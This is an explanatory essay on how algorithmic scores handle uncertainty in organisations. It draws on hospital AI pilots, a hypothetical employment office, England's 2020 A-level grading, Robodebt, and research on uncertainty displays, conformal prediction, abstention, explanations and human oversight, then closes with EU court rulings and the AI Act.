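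Developers test such a tool against "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct. They usually summarise the result as an AUC, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Tool | Reported result | Developers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | average of three radiologists' estimates |
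| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | biopsy results |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | laboratory results, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | diagnoses by four radiologists |

(The figures for brain tumours come from a similar measure that suits outlines better.)

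All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious". The group then put one of the hospital's own outlines on the screen and found that it was patchy too. Each person in the group would have drawn the tumour differently, and their profession had several standards that gave different answers. The managers testing the bone-age tool realised that they didn't know how often their colleagues agreed with one another, or how often the same colleague would give the same answer twice.

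The way developers had collected the correct answers also troubled them. The experts who judged images for the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted to give people and the tool the same information. A radiologist who ignored earlier images when diagnosing a patient would be guilty of malpractice.

Errors in the answers treated as correct can make a tool look worse or better than it is. Studies that Lebovitz and colleagues cite put diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases. Suppose the experts' yes-or-no answers are wrong in 15 of 100 cases. A perfect tool would agree with the experts in only 85 cases. A tool that had learned to copy all their mistakes would agree in all 100, so a hospital that chose the tool with the higher rate of agreement would choose the worse one.

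The problem here was that the experts could not be sure their judgements were correct, even though they were trying to judge the right thing rather than a poor proxy for it. This also makes the disappointing pilot results hard to interpret. For the mammogram tool, the hospital mostly used a single radiologist's judgement as the correct answer, which is weaker evidence than the biopsies the developers used.

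The employment office has more reliable answers to train a model on, provided it accurately records who found work. It would have the same problem as the hospital if it trained the model on caseworkers' opinions about who needed a course.

### Who answers for an error

Suppose the jobseeker with a score of 33% takes the long course, and while she is there the new warehouse hires people with less experience. She complains that the office cost her a job. The caseworker says he followed the band her score put her in, and the analyst says she only supplied a forecast. The head of the office says the threshold was reasonable, and the software company says it never told anyone to use a threshold.

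Luhmann's distinction between responsibility and accountability helps separate the issues these people are arguing about. In his sense, people take responsibility when they absorb uncertainty by turning unclear evidence into a conclusion that others can build on. They are accountable if they have to answer for errors. One person may do both, but the roles can also fall to different people, as when a junior lawyer settles a doubtful point in a contract and the partner who signs it answers for the mistake.

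Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, apply this distinction to algorithms. They argue that algorithms absorb uncertainty in organisational decisions and so can take responsibility, but that nobody can hold them accountable for errors. An organisation that uses them spreads responsibility across people and technology, and its members are likely to dispute who is accountable. Besio and colleagues expect this mismatch between responsibility and accountability to affect trust within the organisation and its capacity to innovate. In the employment office, for instance, caseworkers who expect to take the blame for the analyst's model might stop trusting her, and the head might refuse to try a better model.

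One objection is that only an agent can be responsible. Adensamer and colleagues cite a definition of responsibility as an obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and a program can't have obligations. They add that people can be responsible for their use of a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to question it. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* links accountability to the organised rules by which institutions reward or punish conduct, and responsibility to everyday praise and blame. It would be odd to call a program responsible in that sense too. Even Grothe-Hammer, one of Besio's co-authors, accepts that an algorithm never chooses.

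It would be clearer to say that the program absorbs uncertainty and that people are responsible for letting it. Besio and colleagues could fairly answer that they use "responsibility" in Luhmann's sense, for a kind of work that the program does whether or not anyone can blame it. But that makes the term very broad. If two caseworkers toss a coin for the last place on a course, hardly anyone would say that the coin took responsibility, though it settled the matter. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the word matters because a manager who wants to avoid blame would be glad to hear that the algorithm took responsibility.

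Grothe-Hammer notes that organisations also sometimes hold someone responsible who had hardly anything to do with the decision. In *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner propose that nobody's responsibility should exceed their practical power to decide. Employees who are not allowed to overrule a system or get it changed can't have final responsibility for its results. By this standard, the caseworker should answer for what he learned or failed to ask in the interview, and the head for the threshold and for showing him only the word "low".

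Adensamer and colleagues also warn that nobody may be responsible for some tasks. Power often moves from staff to outside developers, who know less about the daily work. Adensamer and colleagues recommend assigning each task, including testing the data and software, before the system starts. The office can then at least identify who should have noticed that the records ended before the warehouse opened.

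Beckers and Teubner, in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, argue that individual accountability fails in some cases because the actions of people and algorithms are too closely intertwined. They propose treating the combination as a collective actor, much as the law already lets people sue a company without finding out which employee made the mistake. This could help the jobseeker, who needs somebody to complain to, but the office would still have to decide which of its staff should correct the model.

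### When the model has gone out of date

The American hospital's tools could not learn from new patients because regulators had approved a fixed version of each. Developers needed further approval to improve it. With a fixed version, doctors know which tool they are using, but the tool can't adjust if the hospital buys different scanners or starts to treat different kinds of patients.

If the employment office refits its model every month, the scores can follow the local economy more closely, which reduces uncertainty about jobseekers' prospects. But refitting also adds uncertainty about how the office will treat them, because two jobseekers with identical data may get different bands in March and April. An appeal panel in September will need to know which version of the model was in use.

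It also takes time to notice that a model has become inaccurate. Suppose the model gives a group of jobseekers a 30% chance of finding work, but the true rate has fallen to 25%. The office again needs about 320 cases to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. If 40 such people register each month, it needs eight months to collect the cases and six more to learn whether the last of them found work. The office will have used the outdated score for over a year before it has good evidence that the score is wrong.

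The office then has to find out why the gap appeared. The labour market may have weakened, the course may be keeping people from applying for jobs, or clerks may have started recording qualifications differently. In each case, refitting the model would bring the forecasts back into line with the results, but it would not fix a bad course or careless records.

### How people adapt to a score

Past records describe people who didn't know about the score, and people may act differently once they do. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

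In the office's simple two-factor model, someone who has been out of work for nine months scores 36% with a vocational certificate and 29% without one. Only the lower score qualifies for the long course, so a jobseeker who wants the course has a reason not to mention her certificate.

Suppose 100 people with certificates hide them, so they look the same in the database as 100 people who have none. If the course makes no difference to their chances, 36 of the first group and 29 of the second find work, or 65 out of 200. When the analyst refits the model, it gives all of them a score of about 33%.

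Twice as many people now qualify for the course. If the office can't pay for them all, it may lower the threshold to 30%. The 100 people who really have no certificate then lose their places, although they told the truth and their prospects haven't changed. The office knows less about both groups than it did before it used the question to allocate courses.

An organisation may also want people to adapt to a score. A borrower who pays her bills on time to improve her credit score has become a better customer. A jobseeker who earns a certificate to raise her score might also improve her prospects. But she might instead choose the shortest course that counts, and the form records both certificates the same way.

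An organisation can make a score harder to game by keeping the scoring rules secret, as the Polish labour ministry tried to do. People then can't tell whether their score contains a mistake, and those who learn the rules from a friendly caseworker have an advantage. Asking for documents is fairer, but somebody has to check them and decide what to do about people who have lost theirs.

Staff also adapt their behaviour to the score, and Adensamer and colleagues cite a German working paper that describes the resulting errors as especially hard to prevent. If caseworkers adjust the answers to get the band they prefer, as some Polish counsellors did, the data used to train the next model will partly reflect those preferences. The analyst may then mistake a change in caseworkers' habits for a change in jobseekers.

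### England's A-level grades in 2020

British universities choose most school-leavers by their A-level grades. When Covid-19 closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the exams and the English regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. Ofqual feared that teachers would grade too generously, and that lenient schools would gain an advantage over strict ones.

Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For large classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It started from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in previous exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the ranking. In small classes, where a school's past results predicted grades poorly, teachers' grades counted partly or fully.

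In a class of 20 at a school where one history student in 20 usually fails, the model could fail the student ranked last even if her teacher expected her to get a C. The ranking showed that 19 classmates were ahead of her, but not how far ahead. The model might predict the number of failures across the country quite well without identifying which students would have failed.

The results were released on 13 August. *When Postal Codes Matter More Than Studying*, by Kikerpill, Siibak and Männiste, cites another study for the claim that the algorithm lowered nearly 36% of the grades of students from more marginalised groups. Press reports at the time gave 36% as the share of all entries in England that were one grade below the teachers' assessment, so the figure probably doesn't describe only disadvantaged students.

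Kikerpill and colleagues studied 329 news articles about the controversy over Ofqual's grading formula and sorted the arguments by what people meant by fairness. For some, fairness meant that an authority should apply its rule correctly. For others, it meant that the authority should meet people's legitimate expectations, treat like cases alike or give students what their work deserved. Ofqual could apply its formula correctly and still satisfy only the first group. A student who had worked hard at a school with poor past results had good reason to think her work deserved a higher grade.

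The grades were supposed to settle who could go to university, but they left students unsure whether their grades would stand. Just before results day, ministers promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, it replaced the model's grades with teachers' grades wherever the teachers' grades were higher.

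Universities had already turned applicants away because of the first set of grades and now had to find room for many of them. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Teachers' grades thus had the weakness Ofqual had feared, and students with strict teachers could still lose out to those with generous ones. The doubts also reached the next year's pupils, one of whom complained in the news articles that changes to his own exams would reward people who had done less work.

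### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with tax records to find people who had been overpaid. Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds figures for the whole year. Where the government lacked fortnightly details, its model simply divided the annual income by 26.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The total for the year is correct, but she now appears to have earned A$13,000 while she was out of work.

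Under a simplified benefit rule, a person can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each additional dollar. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore reduce her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850, even though the government had paid her exactly what it owed. The average also understates her earnings while she had a job, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error doesn't offset the debt.

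Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people with casual or seasonal work, who are more likely than most to need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

Officials had previously done more to check such cases themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to show that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A woman whose old employer had closed might be sure that she owed nothing but be unable to prove it. The government had obtained a definite figure for her debt by leaving her to find the missing evidence.

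In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was unlawful. The following year it promised to refund about A$720 million, which meant reopening some 470,000 debts it had treated as settled. A royal commission investigated the scheme and reported in 2023.

The mistake was to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The annual incomes were mostly correct, and the calculation was a division by 26 that anyone can follow, with no machine learning or secret formula.

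### Scores that reduce uncertainty overall

Some scores remove more doubt than they create. The lung radiologists spent longer on each scan but were more confident in their diagnoses. Credit scoring let banks answer applications in much less than a week, so applicants could learn sooner whether to look for a loan elsewhere.

The chest X-ray tool, another promising case, only moved urgent patients up the queue, and a radiologist still read every image. Hospital managers decided to proceed with it despite a disappointing pilot because a false alarm did little harm. They were less willing to accept missed emergencies, since a patient wrongly rated as normal might wait longer.

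An organisation can test a score by comparing the doubt it removes from decisions with the doubt it adds in review, appeal and maintenance, using staff time as a rough common measure. Suppose caseworkers at the employment office used to be unsure about 300 of 1,000 jobseekers and spent 20 minutes on each uncertain case, or 100 hours in all. The table shows what might happen after the office introduces the bands.

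| Work after the bands | Office with 1,000 jobseekers | Office with 10,000 jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing disagreements with the band (12% of cases, 20 minutes each) | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Appeals (1.5% of cases, 2 hours each) | 30 hours | 300 hours |
| Checking and refitting the model | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Total | 115 hours | 745 hours |
| Total before the bands | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

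The model takes about as long to maintain in both offices, so the same score adds work in the small office and cuts work by a quarter in the large one. These figures are invented, but an office could collect real ones by introducing the bands in some branches first.

The number of hours saved doesn't show whether the decisions are right. A score that saves 255 hours but sends 200 people on the wrong course may not be worth using, so the office should compare how often its decisions turn out to be mistaken before and after the change. It should also count the time and worry of people outside the organisation. Robodebt could look efficient to the government as long as nobody counted the evenings recipients spent searching for payslips.

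An absence of appeals can also mislead. Polish jobseekers couldn't appeal against their profiles, so the offices spent nothing on appeals, whether or not the profiles were right. An organisation can find errors that nobody reports by taking a random sample of the cases it considers settled and reworking them from the original evidence. If a fifth of the debts in a scheme like Robodebt were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 would include no wrong debts is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

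## Whether showing uncertainty and requiring human review help

The analyst in the employment office had three reasons to doubt the jobseeker's score of 33%, but the caseworker saw only the band, "low". The office could show caseworkers the analyst's doubts, add an explanation to each score, or have the program decline to score doubtful cases. It could also require caseworkers to form an opinion before they see the band, or to review the band before it takes effect. Each of these remedies changes something different and can fail in a different way.

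### Ranges and confidence levels

If the caseworker's screen showed "33%, range 28% to 38%" instead of "low", he could see that the woman might belong in the middle band, and he would have a reason to ask her more questions. But he couldn't tell from the range which band is right, or whether she will find work.

A good display of uncertainty should lead people to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who showed people how confident an AI system was in each recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

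Telling a caseworker which cases a model finds doubtful helps only if she can do better on them than the model. For example, a model might be right in 90% of the 50 cases it marks as confident and 60% of the 50 it marks as doubtful, for a total of 75. If the caseworker decides the doubtful cases and is also right in 60% of them, the total is still 75. If she is right in 80% of them, perhaps because she can ask about things the form leaves out, it rises to 85.

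How uncertainty is expressed matters too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. They seem to have become warier of right and wrong answers alike. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment on skin cancer screening. When participants saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency (for example, "7 out of 10"), they relied on the model more appropriately and were less influenced by their existing beliefs. The results varied with people's age and familiarity with statistics, so an office would have to test a format on its own staff.

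People may also rely on the uncertainty display instead of checking the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that marked uncertainty in language models' answers at the level of single words, stated relations or the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable, but apparently didn't help them find its errors. Marks on relations didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have used the marks as a substitute for outside evidence.

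Explaining an AI's uncertainty sometimes makes hardly any difference to people's confidence or reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.78 out of 7, the same as people who got no explanation. How much they said they relied on the AI didn't differ significantly either. Across all groups, people were almost as confident when the advice was wrong (about 5.7) as when it was right (about 5.8).

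### Sets of possible answers

A program can also list every answer it can't rule out. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis that lists two diseases, B and D, at a confidence level of 95%. If the patient turns out to have disease C, the list was wrong. A higher confidence level generally makes the list longer.

Conformal prediction, the usual method, starts with past cases that the model hasn't learned from. The analyst measures how badly the model's prediction fitted the true answer in each case, and finds the cutoff that 90% of the cases fall within. For a new person, the program lists all the answers that fall within this cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the true answer. This holds even if the model is poor, but the lists will then be long.

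The 90% is an average over all the lists, and it can mislead people about the short ones. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 50 jobseekers an 80% chance of finding work and another 50 a 50% chance. With a 90% guarantee, the program lists only "will find work" for the first 50, and is right for 40 of them. For the other 50 it lists both "will find work" and "won't", which can't be wrong. So 90 of the 100 lists include the actual outcome, but the single-outcome lists, the only ones that give the caseworker any information, are right only 80% of the time.

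*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises researchers who rely on one-answer sets in this way. Such sets are often more accurate than a model's other predictions, but the conformal method doesn't guarantee that they will be.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases an analyst might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for any number of cases, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. By a standard formula, an analyst who sets a 90% cutoff from 20 cases has about a 7% chance of getting lists that contain the truth less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the lists will usually contain the truth between 88% and 92% of the time.

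Sets can still help people. In a preregistered trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length sets with the same guarantee. This suggests that people can use a list's length as a sign of doubt, but it doesn't show that a list is better than a single answer with a percentage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider the value of these sets for human decisions still elusive, because it is unclear how the guarantee relates to what decision-makers want. A doctor given a set containing diseases B and D can order a test to distinguish them, whereas a caseworker who reads "will find work or won't" learns only that the program couldn't rule out either outcome.

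### Systems that decline to answer

A program could reduce the harm from wrong scores by withholding those most likely to be wrong. Designers often evaluate this idea by simulation, assuming that people who get no advice will decide as if the AI didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 American hospital clinicians.

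Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. They assessed the first three cases without help. For the other six, an AI model rated the likelihood of each condition. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all its ratings. The rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong ratings and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's rating was, or would have been, replaced by this message.

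| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients without the condition who got treatment for it | Patients with the condition who got no treatment for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong AI ratings shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Those ratings withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still failed to treat a condition in 42% of the patients who had it, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld rating to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. For this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

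The experiment probably overstates how much withholding ratings helps, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which ratings to withhold. A system in actual use would have to estimate which of its ratings are wrong.

Experience with such tools may help. Among clinicians who had used them in their practice, the share of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not be the reason. Jabbour and colleagues cite *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) as evidence that people can learn how far to trust an AI's signals. Participants predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and in one version of the task the AI was right more often when its confidence was low. People can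 learn such a pattern only if they find out which answers were right, and the employment office waits six months to find out.

A blank score could have the same effect in the employment office. A caseworker who sees no band may assume the jobseeker doesn't need a course. The Flemish service avoids this by giving top priority to people it can't score.

Withholding AI advice on some decisions can also change how people treat the advice they get on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. The AI withheld advice from some of them on two of the middle decisions, then advised everyone on the last two. Among people who considered themselves most expert, those who had earlier gone without advice accepted 53.3% of this later advice, compared with 38.2% for those who had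 always received it. Among the rest, the corresponding figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues think silence spares confident people the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with their own. Another possible reason is that two pointless corrections may have annoyed the experts. When the first group got silence, the second group got a recommendation to pick a particular good option, even if they had already picked one that was just as good. The AI's silences were also random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment tested people's willingness to accept advice, not their ability to reject bad advice.

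### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether a score makes sense. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, still far below the AI's past accuracy of roughly 76%. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, whether the AI was right or wrong. Staff could therefore easily believe that explanations help even when their decisions haven't improved.

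These explanations may have failed because people can't follow how a complicated model works, but some systems theorists think people don't have to. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding*, start from Luhmann's view that communication doesn't move a thought from one head to another. They argue that an explanation succeeds if the recipient can accept or reject it with enough confidence for the situation, even without understanding it perfectly. The recipient also has to be able to ask further questions, so Keenan and Sokol want explanations to work more like a dialogue.

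On this view, the jobseeker needs to know that she would have scored 36% instead of 33%, and landed in the middle band, if she had been out of work for nine months rather than ten. She doesn't need the formula behind the score. If she says she spent four of those ten months nursing her father, someone should be able to tell her whether that would change anything.

An explanation can succeed in this sense and still be false. Keenan and Sokol warn that many explanations come from a second model, built afterwards to account for the first, and can look plausible without being correct. A caseworker could accept such an explanation, pass it on and satisfy everyone. The office's analyst should therefore check against the original model whether the woman's months out of work made the difference before the office tells her that they did.

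### Making people think first

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation. But they rated the most effective designs lowest, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

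Later work is consistent with this. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. This is a better result than those for explanations alone, but because the two were combined, it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the reflection.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If a caseworker with 40 cases a day spends two minutes on each writing down her own opinion first, she loses 80 minutes. Staff who dislike the step may also type anything that lets them continue, and their entries would then look like independent opinions in the office's records. The office could limit the step to cases near a threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to change the offer.

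### Requiring a person to review the score

Many rules require a person to check an algorithm's result before it takes effect. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He objects first that people can't do the checking these policies require, since experiments show that they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it was right. His more serious objection is that promising human oversight makes an algorithm look legitimate without improving it. A government can then justify using an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

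Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. This would put the burden on the agency that wants the score instead of on the caseworker who has seven minutes to review it.

Human review has worked in at least one real system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the program show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but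 they had other information about each family, including what the caller had just told them.

This is compatible with Green's argument that agencies should test oversight, which is what happened here. It also suggests that review is more worthwhile when the reviewer knows a relevant fact missing from the model's data, because the task is then much easier. Otherwise, the reviewer has to combine the same facts better than the model does, which people rarely manage. If a model is right about 80 of 100 jobseekers, a caseworker might reverse only the six forecasts that conflict with something she has just learned. If five of those six were wrong, the number of correct forecasts rises to 84.

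An office can test whether human review helps by giving reviewers some scores it knows to be wrong. If they catch only two out of 20, their signatures on other files are weak evidence that those scores are right. The office would have to correct the planted errors before they affect anyone. It would also have to tell staff that it runs such tests, or the reviewers would reasonably feel tricked.

### Leaving room for judgement where the rules run out

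A different approach is to decide where in the process people need to use judgement, rather than adding a reviewer at the end. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from the French sociologist Michel Crozier. In the 1960s, Crozier described a state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power that no rule had given them. The strict rules had moved discretion to the people who handled what the rules couldn't predict.

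Pääkkönen and colleagues expect the same of algorithms. In Los Angeles, a program ranked homeless people for housing from their survey answers. Nobody could override the ranking in the ordinary way, but the staff who recorded the answers had to interpret them. Different agencies judged the same applicants differently, partly by their attitude. Polish counsellors had similar power over the answers they entered.

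Pääkkönen and colleagues advise looking for these uncertain points and designing for them instead of trying to eliminate them. For example, they suggest that a judge could make her own prediction before seeing a risk score, and that she and the program could each list reasons if their predictions differ widely. A housing program could record who entered each answer, so that analysts could see whether some staff consistently enter different answers from others. They stress that these are ideas for further research, not tested recommendations.

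In the employment office, the uncertain points include missing data, scores near a threshold and facts the form has no box for. If 150 of the 1,000 jobseekers score within five points of the 35% threshold, and a caseworker spends 20 extra minutes on each, the office needs 50 hours, which it could find the time to do properly. Spending the same extra time on all 1,000 would take 333 hours.

The Los Angeles case shows a weakness in this approach. Judgement has the most influence at uncertain points, even when it is bad judgement, as when staff marked applicants by their attitude. Leaving room for judgement therefore works only if somebody can see how people use it. Others can read a written reason for an override, but they can't see when staff have interpreted a survey answer creatively.

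### When a score is already a decision

European law relied on human involvement long before most of these experiments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts only solely automated decisions. Where it allows them for a contract or with consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. For years, companies that calculate scores could say that the bank made the decision, and the bank could say that its staff had made it, so it wasn't solely automated.

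The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case noted that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The agency must then meet the conditions of Article 22, even though the lender issues the refusal.

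The ruling focuses on how organisations use a score, whatever they call it. The Court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, so companies can still dispute where that threshold lies. The case also concerned a score that one company sells to another, so applying the ruling to an office whose own caseworkers almost always follow a band is an inference, though the reasoning seems to fit.

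Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile phone company because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too poor a risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

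Keenan and Sokol could agree with most of this, since the Court also asked for an explanation a person can use rather than a copy of the model. But the explanation must describe what the company actually applied, so being plausible is not enough. The requirement also has a drawback for the office, because a jobseeker who learns that her certificate kept her off the long course also learns to leave it out next time.

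### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than a right to human intervention. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

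The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, along with software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. The employment office's model would probably fall into the second category. The Act probably would not cover a hand-written points table like the Polish one, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. It would exclude Robodebt's division by 26 for the same reason. Its oversight duties therefore do not cover some of the simplest systems, which can do as much harm as complex ones.

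The reference to automation bias is welcome, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A company could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning and a training course, which is the kind of oversight Green criticises. The company could also plant known errors and measure how many its staff catch. The Act is stricter in one case, when police or others identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

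Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 EU lawmakers adopted a package that postponed them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind a bank or an employment office at the end of 2026.

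The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it. One change would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the member states' first compromise text, an early draft, seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* follows a different clause, on using personal data for AI, which negotiators demoted in May and restored in September.

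The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once it has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 and both rulings continue to apply until the two sides reach a deal and it takes effect.
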